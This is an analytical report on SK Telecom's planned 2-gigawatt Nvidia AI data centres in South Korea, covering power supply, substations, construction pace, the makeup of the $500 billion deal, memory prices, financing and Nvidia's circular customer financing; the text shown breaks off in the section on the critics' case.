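The main difficulty in supplying 2 gigawatts is location. Most of the country's large power stations are on the coasts, including the nuclear reactors in the southeast, and much of its solar power is in the southwest, but demand is concentrated around Seoul. The government estimated in 2022 that the capital region had about 60% of the country's data centres and 70% of their power demand. SK hynix's new factories in Yongin, south of Seoul, will add to demand there.

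New power lines to the capital take a very long time to build. In April 2025 the state-controlled utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), completed a 345-kilovolt line between Dangjin and Asan, southwest of Seoul, after about two decades of work. The line was more than twelve years late, largely because of disputes with residents and local authorities. In August 2024 the city of Hanam, on the edge of Seoul, refused permission for a converter station that would receive power from the east coast. The refusal held up a nationally important project for months before KEPCO won its appeal that December.

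SK Telecom avoids much of this by building in the south. Ulsan is close to several nuclear reactors, so power for the site would not have to travel to Seoul. The distance from customers hardly matters. Seoul is about 305 kilometres away, and a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to get there and back through optical fibre, far less time than a language model takes to produce a sentence.

The government also wants new data centres outside the capital region, to relieve the grid and bring investment elsewhere. A distributed energy law that took effect in June 2024 lets it require projects of 10 megawatts or more to pass a grid impact assessment. Since 2023, KEPCO has also been able to refuse or delay new connections of 5 megawatts or more that would endanger the supply to others. A one-gigawatt site is 100 times the 10-megawatt threshold. Several members of the National Assembly proposed special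 laws for AI data centres in 2025, partly to make permits easier to get. Easier permits would reduce paperwork and perhaps save some months, but KEPCO would still have to build any power lines the site needed.

SK Telecom says it will choose sites in connection with the government's regional development goals and power supply plans. This should help with permits, but it also gives the company a reason to spread its data centres over the southeast, the southwest and Chungcheong. That could slow the programme, because each new location will need its own land, substation and local agreement. The quickest course would be to concentrate on Ulsan, where SK has land, a supportive city government and a project under way.

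Residents have opposed data centres too. In Goyang, northwest of Seoul, people living near a planned site objected because they feared noise and electromagnetic fields. Similar protests are less likely at the first Ulsan site, which is in an industrial complex with few close neighbours. But the power lines and substations for a full gigawatt would affect a wider area, and SK Telecom should expect opposition to them.

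### Where the power could come from

SK Telecom says South Korea has a stable power supply based on nuclear power and liquefied natural gas (LNG). This fairly describes how the country generates electricity, but it does not explain how SK Telecom would get 2 gigawatts. The table shows roughly what each source would have to provide to run the site at full power around the clock.

| Source | Needed for a constant 2 GW | Main difficulty |
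|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | About one and a half of South Korea's newer 1.4 GW reactors | Existing reactors already supply the grid, and a new one takes about a decade |
| Gas | About 2 million tonnes of LNG a year, around 5% of the country's imports | Fuel prices and carbon emissions |
| Solar | About 13 GW of panels, plus storage | Land, new lines, and power for nights and cloudy weeks |

The solar figure assumes panels average about 15% of their maximum output over a year, which is typical for South Korea. The gas figure assumes an efficient modern plant that turns about 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

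Gas is the most practical extra source for the first large site. SK appears to have chosen Ulsan partly because an affiliate, SK Gas, has an LNG power plant nearby, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*. A nearby plant reduces the need for long transmission lines, but the data centre still needs a grid connection because the plant will sometimes stop for maintenance or break down. Without the grid, the data centre would then have to shut down too, unless it had a second plant or a lot of backup generators.

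Nuclear power suits a data centre's steady demand, but SK Telecom would be buying electricity from a shared grid. If it takes 2 gigawatts that existing reactors produce, other users will need power from elsewhere, and in the short term that probably means running gas or coal plants for more hours. Renewable contracts could offset part of that extra generation over a year, but they would do little on a winter night unless someone also paid for storage.

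In the early 2030s, the site would probably run on ordinary grid power, with some gas generation near Ulsan and renewable contracts for customers that want them. This would work technically, but the site's emissions and electricity costs would depend heavily on LNG, which South Korea has to import.

### Substations and the Hyosung agreement

Even next to a power station, a gigawatt data centre needs equipment that can handle the current. Delivering 1 gigawatt at 22.9 kilovolts, a common distribution voltage in South Korea, would require about 25,000 amperes through each of the three conductors that carry alternating current. At 345 kilovolts it would require about 1,700 amperes, which allows far fewer and thinner cables. The data centre must therefore have a substation that takes power from the grid at 345 kilovolts and steps it down for the buildings. The substation's transformers are huge,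 and manufacturers build them to order.

On 16 November 2026 SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean maker of power equipment, mainly to secure what it needs for 345-kilovolt substations. *AI 돌릴 서버 있어도 전기 없으면 멈춘다...SKT·효성중공업 손잡았다* (전, 2026) reported that the companies would discuss plans in advance for producing and delivering equipment with long waiting times. Hyosung would also share its experience operating and maintaining high-voltage substations, and the companies would look for new gigawatt-scale projects to develop together.

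This is useful evidence that SK Telecom is working on the right problem, but weak evidence that a solution is close, because a memorandum to discuss production plans does not reserve a factory slot the way a paid order does. Hyosung already has orders from other buyers, including two large American technology companies that ordered 386.5 billion won ($277 million) worth of its very-high-voltage transformers in September (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders*).

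If a transformer takes two and a half years from order to delivery, one that SK Hyper ordered in January 2027 would arrive in the middle of 2029. Engineers would still need to install and test it, leaving SK Hyper barely enough time to open its first large site in the second half of 2029. If it waited until the end of 2027 to find customers first, it would miss that date by most of a year. This is a good reason to spend money on substations before customers sign, even though SK Hyper could end up with transformers it does not need yet.

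The two companies also plan to test 800-volt direct-current distribution inside data centres. The grid supplies alternating current but chips use direct current, so a conventional data centre converts the power several times, and each conversion wastes some of it. With the new method, the operator converts the power to direct current once and sends it at 800 volts to a point close to the servers. The higher voltage also reduces the current, so cables can be much thinner. A 200 kW rack needs about 3,700 amperes at 54 volts, a common voltage inside today's AI racks, but only 250 amperes at 800 volts.

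If such improvements reduced the site's overhead from 1.2 to 1.15, the same 2 gigawatts could run about 626,000 GPUs instead of 600,000, a modest but worthwhile gain at this scale. SK Telecom and Hyosung are still jointly studying and testing the technology, so the first factory will probably open without it.

### How fast have others built?

SK's schedule at Ulsan is the best guide to how quickly it can build in South Korea. SK broke ground there in August 2025 and allowed 27 months from that date for the first 40 megawatts and 42 months for all 103. A 2-gigawatt site would be about nineteen times as large. SK can build many halls at once, so it would not need nineteen times as long, but its record gives no reason to expect that it could complete 2 gigawatts in a year or two.

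American developers have moved faster. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe started building a site for Oracle and OpenAI in June 2024 and had the first two of eight planned buildings running by September 2025. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and using mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. SK Telecom could copy some of Crusoe's methods, but xAI's use of gas turbines would be difficult to copy in South Korea, where gas is imported and much more expensive.

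SK Telecom is trying to shorten construction. In March it signed a memorandum on prefabricated modules with the server maker Supermicro and the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MOU Signed with Supermicro and Schneider Electric* (2026). Factories would assemble the servers' power and cooling systems as modules, and workers would put these together on site. The factory work can start while builders are still preparing the ground, which could save months, but not if the modules are ready before the substation is.

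SK Telecom was still arranging how to get substation equipment in November 2026, so the 2027 opening that Cherney and Yang reported for the full 2 gigawatts is not credible.

If SK Hyper opens its first site on time and then adds 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems a year, it will reach 2 gigawatts in 2033. At a gigawatt a year it would get there in 2031, but it would have to install the equivalent of the first Ulsan project every five or six weeks. SK Hyper could manage the faster pace by building several sites at once, and Crusoe's progress in Texas suggests that constructing the buildings need not limit the pace. But SK Telecom would have to order transformers for all those sites by about 2028, before it had seen how well the first one was doing.

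## What could add up to $500 billion?

Nvidia and SK Group did not break down the $500 billion or say what period it covers. No official, company filing or analyst appears to have provided a split between memory and data centres since. The available breakdowns conflict with each other, and they cover a larger total, the $750 billion that SK agreed with all its American partners in San Francisco.

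Kim Yong-beom said in a briefing that the whole $750 billion is memory, according to *SK 7500억불·삼성 2000억불…빅테크와 9500억불 반도체 잭팟* (최, 2026). If so, Nvidia's $500 billion must be all memory too. *韩国绑定美国AI产业链！三星、SK海力士与英伟达、博通等签9500亿美元芯片大单* (叶) relays a Reuters report of the same briefing, then describes the $500 billion plan as a further announcement. Readers could easily make the mistake of adding the two overlapping figures to get $1.25 trillion.

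The split that Kim reported for Edaily also supports SK's account, in which the total includes data centres too. The $250 billion that does not involve Nvidia includes Anthropic, whose agreement with SK Telecom is for a data centre rather than memory.

TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) gives the most careful account. The firm counted the Nvidia deal as part of the five-year, $750 billion total and said that the deal covers both memory and data centres. But it also described the summit's 5 gigawatts of data centres, which include SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts, as separate from the chip agreements. The calculations below follow the first statement, which agrees with SK's account. The five-year period for the Nvidia deal is inferred from the larger total.

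Shilov read the $500 billion as all the business the companies expect to do over several years. He thought it probably included SK Telecom's purchases of Nvidia equipment, SK hynix's memory sales to Nvidia, the revenue of other companies that help build the data centres, and perhaps expansion beyond 2 gigawatts. This is the most natural reading of the release, and we can test whether these parts could add up to $500 billion.

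### What a gigawatt costs

In June the investment bank Bernstein priced a Vera Rubin data centre part by part, as described by 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* It put one 72-GPU rack at about $9.1 million, including almost $4 million for the GPUs and $3.2 million for memory and storage. It assumed that a rack draws 220 kilowatts and that racks use 78% of a site's power, which allows 3,557 racks per gigawatt:

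3,557 racks × $9.1 million ≈ $32 billion

$32 billion + $15 billion for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment ≈ **$47 billion per gigawatt**

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia systems, also put the cost at $47 billion per gigawatt (Mujtaba, 2026, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Foxconn's figure for electricity, $1.3 billion a year, matches Bernstein's too, so Foxconn was probably repeating the bank's estimate.

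Bernstein has since lowered its estimate. In October it estimated a cost of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the AI chip, with Vera Rubin the most expensive, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). It also cut its estimate for a rack to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about HBM prices and the amount of flash storage, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Cheaper racks account for about $5.6 billion of the nearly $8 billion reduction per gigawatt, so Bernstein must have changed other assumptions too.

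SK Telecom seems to expect higher costs. SK Hyper's budget of 750 billion won is about 1% of what SK Telecom thinks a gigawatt may cost, which implies more than $50 billion. For a rough calculation, $50 billion per gigawatt is therefore reasonable, though a little high by Bernstein's latest figures. Running costs would not change the result much. At Bernstein's rate, five years of electricity for 2 gigawatts at full power would cost $13 billion.

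### How much is left for memory

At $50 billion per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts would cost $100 billion and leave $400 billion for memory. Over five years, that is $80 billion a year, or about a quarter of SK hynix's annualized third-quarter revenue of roughly $315 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other costs and periods, with percentages given as shares of that $315 billion.

| Data centres in the total | Left for memory | Per year over 2 years | Per year over 5 years | Per year over 10 years |
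|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW at $40 billion per GW | $420 billion | $210 billion (67%) | $84 billion (27%) | $42 billion (13%) |
| 2 GW at $50 billion per GW | $400 billion | $200 billion (63%) | $80 billion (25%) | $40 billion (13%) |
| 2 GW at $80 billion per GW | $340 billion | $170 billion (54%) | $68 billion (22%) | $34 billion (11%) |
| 5 GW at $50 billion per GW | $250 billion | $125 billion (40%) | $50 billion (16%) | $25 billion (8%) |

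The $80 billion case includes a second set of racks, because Bernstein writes off the equipment over six years and a site that runs for much longer will need to replace it. The last row covers Shilov's suggestion of later expansion, using the 5 gigawatts that SK Telecom plans as the first phase of its larger programme. The total cannot include the full 15 gigawatts, which alone would cost about $750 billion.

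None of the two-year cases is plausible. *돈으로도 못 구한다"…AI가 바꾼 메모리 산업* (박, 2026) reported in June that the supply agreement would last two years or more, but for the total to reach $500 billion in two years, Nvidia would have to spend at least $125 billion a year on SK hynix's memory. As of July, Nvidia had committed only $87 billion to all its suppliers for fiscal 2028. SK Telecom also could not build 2 gigawatts in two years.

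The five-year cases are possible but harder to reach than "a quarter of revenue" suggests. Most of SK hynix's revenue comes from ordinary DRAM and flash memory, while Nvidia mainly needs HBM. Bernstein estimated SK hynix's third-quarter HBM sales to all customers at $7.6 billion, or about $30 billion a year. To sell $80 billion of memory a year to Nvidia alone, SK hynix would need much higher HBM prices, much more output, or large sales of other memory.

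A Vera Rubin rack contains $1.09 million of HBM4 and about $0.8 million of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory attached to the Vera processors, according to Bernstein's June figures. If SK hynix supplied both, it would sell about $6.7 billion of memory per gigawatt. To sell $80 billion a year, it would have to supply about 12 gigawatts of new data centres annually, six times the capacity of the whole Korean project.

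Nvidia may be large enough to use that much. A year of revenue at the latest quarter's level of $115.8 billion would equal the price of the racks for about 14 gigawatts. SK hynix would then have to supply over 80% of the memory in them, which is too much for a company with strong rivals. If Nvidia's sales grew by another 70%, about the rate it forecasts for fiscal 2028, the required share would fall to about half. SK hynix had half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter, so it could plausibly supply that. This check is very rough, since Nvidia also sells older systems and does not receive the full price of every rack. But it suggests that the five-year total can be reached only if Nvidia keeps growing quickly and memory stays expensive.

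SK hynix also aims to double its wafer capacity by 2030, according to 叶. That would make a five-year supply plan easier to meet in its later years, though extra output also tends to push prices down.

The ten-year cases need much less growth, and $40 billion a year would be manageable even if memory became somewhat cheaper. But neither the companies nor the government has mentioned a period that long. Five years is the only term officials have given, and it is also the usual length of SK hynix's long-term agreements.

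The two parts of the deal may not cover the same years. Five years from the signing would end in mid-2031, when SK Telecom might have only about 1 gigawatt running. If the companies counted only what they expect to spend by then, the data centres would account for closer to $50 billion and memory for $450 billion, or $90 billion a year. If they counted all 2 gigawatts, regardless of when SK Telecom builds them, the $500 billion would combine spending over different periods.

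### How much of it is counted twice

SK hynix will sell HBM4 to Nvidia, which will build it into Vera Rubin systems and sell some of those to SK Telecom. If the companies added SK hynix's memory sales to the full cost of the data centres, they counted the memory in SK Telecom's systems twice. In Bernstein's June figures, a rack costs $9.1 million, but adding the earlier sale of its HBM4 brings the total to $10.2 million.

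The 2 gigawatts would hold about 7,100 such racks. The overlap depends on how much of the memory inside them comes from SK hynix:

- It is about $8 billion if SK hynix supplies only the HBM4, the one part that the joint release says will come from it.
- It rises to $13 billion if SK hynix supplies the LPDDR5X as well.
- It could reach $23 billion if SK hynix and its subsidiary Solidigm also supply all the flash storage, which seems unlikely.

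The best guess for the overlap is $8 billion to $13 billion, or about 2–3% of the total. It is small because nearly all the memory in a $400 billion supply plan would go into data centres outside the Korean project, and SK Telecom would not pay for those.

Double counting could be more serious if the total includes other companies' revenue, as Shilov suggests. A server maker may buy GPUs from Nvidia, install them in racks and sell the racks to SK Telecom. The GPUs for 2 gigawatts would cost about $28 billion, so adding Nvidia's revenue to the server maker's would count that $28 billion twice. There is no evidence that the companies did this, but they have not explained how they reached their total.

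### How the total depends on memory prices

Rising prices can increase the dollar value of a supply plan even if the number of chips stays the same. In June, Bernstein put the price of HBM4 at about $16.60 per gigabyte and expected it to reach about $53 by 2027, when Nvidia would be shipping Vera Rubin in large numbers. At that price, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin GPU would cost about $15,300 instead of $4,800. Bernstein has since changed its HBM price assumption, but even a much smaller increase would add tens of billions of dollars to a five-year plan.

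SK hynix's revenue has more than quadrupled in a year, rising 32% in the third quarter alone, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026). In late 2025, the whole company's annualized revenue was about $74 billion at the current exchange rate, less than the $80 billion a year that the five-year case would require from Nvidia alone.

The companies did not say which prices they used in July. The choice matters, because SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than 25% between the second quarter and the third. If HBM followed the same path, memory worth $400 billion at second-quarter prices would be worth over $500 billion at third-quarter prices. (HBM prices are usually fixed about a year ahead, so they would probably follow more slowly.)

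Prices could also fall a long way. Jim Handy, a memory analyst interviewed in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026), expects them to return eventually to their 2024 levels. He thinks Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which he estimates spend about 40% of their revenue on capital projects, will slow that spending once AI demand stops growing fast enough to justify it. SK hynix's shares had fallen about 34% in the three months before the interview, so apparently many investors had similar worries.

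The next table shows how lower prices would change the five-year case if Nvidia bought the same amount of memory. The data centres would also cost less, because memory and storage make up about a third of the cost of a rack.

| Average memory price over the period | Memory sales | Data centres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the five-year case | $400 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| 25% lower | $300 billion | $94 billion | $394 billion |
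| 50% lower | $200 billion | $89 billion | $289 billion |
| 75% lower | $100 billion | $83 billion | $183 billion |

A later price fall would reduce sales less. If prices held for two years and then halved for the remaining three, memory sales would come to $280 billion and the total to about $370 billion. Minimum prices in the supply contract would also help, as long as Nvidia kept to them. A minimum of 80% of the starting price would keep memory sales at or above $320 billion. Nvidia might also buy more memory per GPU once prices fell, for example by going back to taller HBM stacks, but it would need to buy twice as much to make up for a halved price.

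Most forecasts for the next year are better for SK hynix. 박 (2026), in *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다*, reported that the shortage of ordinary DRAM and its high prices were expected to last into 2027. In July TrendForce thought the contract price of server DRAM might keep rising through the second half of 2027, though more slowly. These forecasts do not contradict Handy, who gave no date for the fall, and they cover less than a third of a five-year agreement. New factories will be opening for several more years before the plan ends in 2031, so prices at the peak of a shortage are a poor guide to prices in those years.

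### What kind of number is it?

The $500 billion is best described as the combined expected sales of several companies, so no single company would record the whole sum as revenue. SK hynix would receive the money for memory, Nvidia most of the money for GPUs and networking, and construction and equipment companies much of the rest. TrendForce warned that even the memory sales depend on how much customers order, what they pay, whether new chips pass their tests and how well production goes.

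Only a small part of the $500 billion can be investment, meaning spending on buildings and equipment that a company will use for years. The $100 billion for the data centres would qualify. Nvidia's memory purchases would not, because the memory goes into products that Nvidia sells. SK hynix will have to invest heavily in factories to make this memory. If it spends about 35% of its sales on factories, as it reportedly aims to, $400 billion of memory sales would support about $140 billion of investment. But the companies did not mention factories in the release, and adding the cost of factories to the memory sales that pay for them would be another form of double counting.

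Nvidia may well intend to buy the $400 billion of memory that SK hynix would supply in the five-year case, but it has not promised to. *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동* (송, 2026) quotes Kim Yong-beom as saying that Korean companies had secured firm advance orders, which would make most of the total a purchase commitment. Nvidia's accounts do not support this, because even in November its commitments to all its suppliers together were $390 billion, less than SK hynix alone would receive.

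The total also isn't value added, which is a company's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it bought from others. Economists use value added to measure a business's contribution to national output. The distinction matters for the government's claims about the benefit to South Korea, because much of the $100 billion for data centres would pay for equipment that Nvidia and its suppliers make abroad. That equipment adds little to Korean output until SK Telecom starts renting it out.

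Memory sales, by contrast, would be mostly value added at current prices. Value added includes profit, wages and the wear on factories, and SK hynix's operating profit alone was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter. If that margin lasted, $400 billion of memory sales would generate at least $320 billion of value added, nearly all of it in South Korea. But these sales are also the part most exposed to a slump. If the next downturn follows the pattern of earlier ones, Handy said, memory makers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters.

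## Who will pay for the data centres, and is the financing circular?

SK Telecom has not yet raised the money for a 2-gigawatt AI factory. The only sum it has approved for its gigawatt-scale sites is SK Hyper's budget of 750 billion won (about $565 million). SK Telecom has estimated that one gigawatt costs about 70 trillion won, so 2 gigawatts would cost about 140 trillion won (about $105 billion), nearly 190 times that budget.

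SK Telecom's board approved the budget on 23 July, the day before the signing in San Francisco. The company will pay it in instalments until 2030, as SK Hyper needs the money, according to *SKT, AIDC 100% 자회사 'SK하이퍼' 신설⋯"2030년까지 7500억 출자* (안, 2026). The budget is small because it covers only early work, and SK Telecom may still pursue the larger plan. If no customer signs, the loss is limited to about four months of SK Telecom's operating profit.

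SK Telecom could not pay for the rest out of its own business. Its operating profit was 552 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.2 trillion won a year at that rate. In recent years it has spent 2 to 3 trillion won a year on networks and other equipment, and has carried roughly 10 trillion won of debt. It could afford a small first factory, though. IEEE ComSoc reported an earlier SK Telecom plan to invest 3.4 trillion won in AI infrastructure by 2028, which would pay for about 49 megawatts at 70 trillion won per gigawatt.

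### Who buys the GPUs?

The amount SK Telecom has to raise depends mostly on whether it buys the GPUs itself. It could lease a building with power and cooling to a tenant that installs its own computers. That would cost about $30 billion for 2 gigawatts, at Bernstein's June figure for everything except the computers. Or it could run an AI cloud, buying the Nvidia systems and renting out computing. It would then pay the full $105 billion and bear the risk that the GPUs stand idle or become outdated.

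The July release describes an AI cloud. However, 안 reported from SK Telecom's November earnings call that SK Hyper is negotiating with three or four global operators at Ulsan. Large operators often bring their own equipment. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, told employees that SK Hyper would develop and build new data centres while SK Telecom worked on business models such as the AI factory (안, 2026, *정재헌 SKT 대표, 'SK하이퍼 출범' 임직원 메시지⋯"AI DC 골든타임 잡겠다"*). The company may well lease some halls to foreign technology companies and fill others with Nvidia systems.

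The table compares the two for 2 gigawatts. The comparison is based on lenders providing 70% of the money and outside investors providing 49% of the rest. The 70% figure is invented, while 49% is the share of SK Horizon that SK Telecom has agreed to sell.

| | SK Telecom as landlord | SK Telecom as AI cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $30 billion | $105 billion |
| Loans | $21 billion | $73.5 billion |
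| Outside investors | $4.4 billion | $15.4 billion |
| SK Telecom | $4.6 billion (6 trillion won) | $16.1 billion (21 trillion won) |

SK Telecom would need to contribute less than three years' operating profit if it acted only as a landlord, an amount it could probably afford over a long construction period. If it acted as a cloud operator, it would need to contribute nearly ten years' operating profit, even if outsiders paid 85% of the cost.

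### Where the money could come from

SK Telecom has already attracted outside investors to its smaller data centres. In August it agreed to sell 49% of SK Horizon for 3.08 trillion won to the American investment firm KKR and a consortium of two Korean firms, IMM Investment and Stonebridge Capital. *네이버 이어 SKT에 '조 단위 베팅'···AI 데이터센터로 몰리는 큰손들* (유, 2026) compares this with NAVER's deal with Nvidia and Brookfield, describing both as ways to share costs too large for one company.

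Only about 1.2 trillion won of this will pay for new SK Horizon shares, according to 안 (2026), in *SKB 'AI DC' 분사한다…'SKT-하이퍼-호라이즌' 데이터센터 3각 체제 구축 [종합]*. The other 1.88 trillion won goes to SK Telecom for shares it would otherwise own. SK Horizon plans to have 318 megawatts of capacity, including eight data centres already running. SK Telecom left gigawatt-scale projects to SK Hyper. SK Telecom could pass its 1.88 trillion won on to SK Hyper, more than tripling that company's funds, but this would still be just over 1% of the cost of 2 gigawatts.

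The larger sites need customers before they can be developed. SK Telecom's finance chief, Park Jong-seok, said in November that long-term contracts were an important basis for raising outside money. He hoped to secure customers for SK Hyper's initial capacity by mid-2027 at the latest. SK Hyper already has building permits for part of its Ulsan capacity, but it will start developing the infrastructure only after agreeing terms with customers, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑⋯"통신·AI 두 축으로 회복과 성장" [종합]*.

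SK Telecom can borrow against a customer's contract. In project finance, which SK Telecom listed among its likely sources of funding, a separate company borrows to build the site and repays the loan from the rent. Lenders can also take the GPUs as security, as they have for the American cloud company CoreWeave. GPUs lose value quickly, so a careful lender will want a reliable tenant to stay until the borrower has repaid most of the loan. SK Telecom has announced no loan of either kind for SK Hyper. Park said SK Horizon's contracts and financing were largely in place, but SK Hyper still had to arrange both.

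The South Korean government could also lend or invest. In December 2025 it launched a 150 trillion won National Growth Fund for industries such as AI and semiconductors. The government backs SK Telecom's plans but does not appear to have promised the Nvidia project any money from the fund.

SK Telecom also owns a stake in the AI developer Anthropic. It invested $100 million in 2023, and the stake is now worth many times as much. Park said the company might sell the stake. The decision would depend on market conditions, SK Telecom's business with Anthropic and how much money it needs for growth. Even if the stake sold for a hypothetical $5 billion, that would cover only about 5% of the cost of 2 gigawatts of data centres.

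He added that the company would have to put in some of its own money even with outside funding. Shareholders may therefore get less. SK Telecom is considering the cost of the data centres as it reviews its policy on dividends and share buybacks for 2027 onward. But its current dividend of 830 won a share each quarter costs only about 700 billion won a year, so a cut could not cover much of the data centres' cost.

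### Can SK Telecom use SK hynix's cash?

SK hynix has far more money. Its net cash of 98.7 trillion won would pay for about 70% of the 2 gigawatts, but SK Telecom has no claim on this cash. SK Telecom was SK hynix's largest shareholder until 2021, when it split in two and transferred the shares to a new investment company, now called SK Square. The Fast Mode listed SK hynix among the 16 companies that would move to the new company. SK Telecom and SK hynix now have the same parent group but mostly different shareholders.

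South Korea's holding-company rules also restrict what SK hynix can buy. The group's holding company, SK Inc., controls SK Square, which controls SK hynix. Under the Fair Trade Act, a company two levels below a holding company could traditionally own shares in a domestic affiliate only if it owned all of them. The Asia Business Daily's *[Comprehensive] Splitting into Telecom and Investment Firms... SKT-Initiated 'Deep Change' Kicks Off* reported in 2021 that SK hynix faced many restrictions on expansion because of its place in the group.

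In late 2025 the government proposed lowering the required stake to 50% for advanced industries such as semiconductors. Under either threshold, SK hynix would need at least half the shares in SK Hyper to invest in it, so it could not take a minority stake as KKR is doing in SK Horizon. SK Telecom would have to give up sole control of SK Hyper, which it created to lead its data-centre programme.

SK hynix's money could reach the project more easily in two ways. SK hynix could rent computing from SK Telecom, as it planned to do in October 2025, but it would have to pay close to the market price because the law also bars companies from unfairly supporting their affiliates. It could also pay dividends. SK Square owns about a fifth of SK hynix, and SK Inc. owns about a third of SK Square, so at most about 7 won of every 100 that SK hynix pays out would reach SK Inc., which could invest it in SK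 Telecom. SK hynix's shareholders are due to receive 100 trillion won for 2026, so the amount reaching SK Inc. could still be several trillion won, but the group has announced no such plan.

### What a rented GPU has to earn

Some customers of an AI cloud rent GPUs by the hour, while large ones reserve thousands for several years, usually at a lower price. SK Telecom has not published a price for the planned cloud, but one can estimate what it would have to charge.

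At $105 billion for 600,000 GPUs, each GPU costs $175,000, including its share of the building. Suppose that SK Telecom keeps it for six years, the period over which Bernstein writes off the equipment, and rents it out 80% of the time. This gives about 42,000 paid hours. Suppose also that all the money costs 8% a year, repaid in equal annual instalments, and that electricity costs what Bernstein estimated:

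| Cost per rented hour | |
|---|---|
| GPU, rest of the system and building | $4.20 |
| Interest | $1.20 |
| Electricity | $0.60 |
| **Break-even price** | **$6.00** |

SK Telecom would need to charge more than this to cover staff, repairs and tax and make a profit. But a building lasts much longer than six years. If SK Telecom spread the $30 billion for land, buildings and power equipment over 20 years, the break-even price would fall to about $5.20.

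The result depends heavily on how long the GPUs stay useful and how many hours SK Telecom can sell. With the building again paid off together with the GPUs, the break-even prices are:

| Useful life | Rented 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $13.10 | $8.20 | $6.90 |
| Six years | $9.60 | $6.00 | $5.10 |

In 2025 cloud companies commonly charged about $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A Rubin GPU can read its memory nearly six times as fast, so $6 would be a reasonable price today. That price may be too high in 2032, when customers will be able to rent much better GPUs. SK Telecom could protect itself with a contract that fixes the price for most of the six years, which its lenders will also want.

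Finding enough customers may be harder than setting the price. At $6 an hour and 80% use, 2 gigawatts would have to bring in about $25 billion a year, nearly twice SK Telecom's current revenue. SK's own companies and other Korean businesses are unlikely to spend that much on one cloud, so SK Telecom will need a few very large customers, probably foreign cloud companies or AI developers. A landlord would need far less, about $3 billion a year in rent to pay off $30 billion of buildings over 20 years at 8%.

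### Why Nvidia's support for its customers is controversial

Financing is circular when a supplier funds or guarantees the customer that buys its products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia systems. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. At its 75% gross margin, the systems cost $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has in effect exchanged $2.5 billion of hardware for shares in the developer. This can be a good investment if the developer succeeds. But the revenue is little evidence of what other people would pay for the developer's AI, because Nvidia funded the purchase itself.

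The dispute grew in late July, just after the SK signing. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of debt for a 10-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio, alongside $350 billion in chip financing. Critics called the arrangement circular. *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026) counted it as Nvidia's third plan in under a year to back OpenAI.

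Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee on 17 August, with a limit of $105 billion. It covers the value of the completed data centres at the Ohio site, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years from the developer SB Energy. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, described how it works:

1. OpenAI fails to meet its obligations under a lease, or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same rent.
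3. If it cannot, it tries to sell the property.
4. Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains, up to the limit.
5. OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

This protects Nvidia much better than a promise to pay OpenAI's rent would. But Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is already in trouble, which is when OpenAI's promise to repay is worth least. The other safeguards could fail at the same time. If OpenAI stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant or a buyer.

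In return, Nvidia received a stake in SB Energy and the exclusive right to supply the chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Based on Bernstein's two price estimates for a Vera Rubin rack, that equipment would cost roughly $145 billion to $175 billion. The guarantee therefore helps Nvidia win orders worth more than the maximum it could have to pay. The guarantee takes effect in phases, and Kress expected the first to begin in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, according to Jon Peddie Research. She said Nvidia could owe at most $3.5 billion under similar guarantees for other AI cloud companies.

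Nvidia also supports its customers in other ways. It bought $58.1 billion of shares in AI companies in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has also agreed to spend $29 billion on cloud services (GfxSpeak, *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*). The cloud companies may provide those services using GPUs they bought from Nvidia. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totalled $540 billion, according to Shilov, $150 billion more than its supply commitments alone.

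### The critics' case and the replies

Critics worry that some of the demand for AI chips depends on suppliers' support. If Nvidia's profits fell, it would have less to invest in its customers, they would buy fewer GPUs, and its profits would fall further. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, which could reduce both its sales and the value of its shares in customers. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent had this problem around 2001, after lending billions of dollars to young network companies. When those companies failed, the equipment makers lost both orders and the money they had lent.

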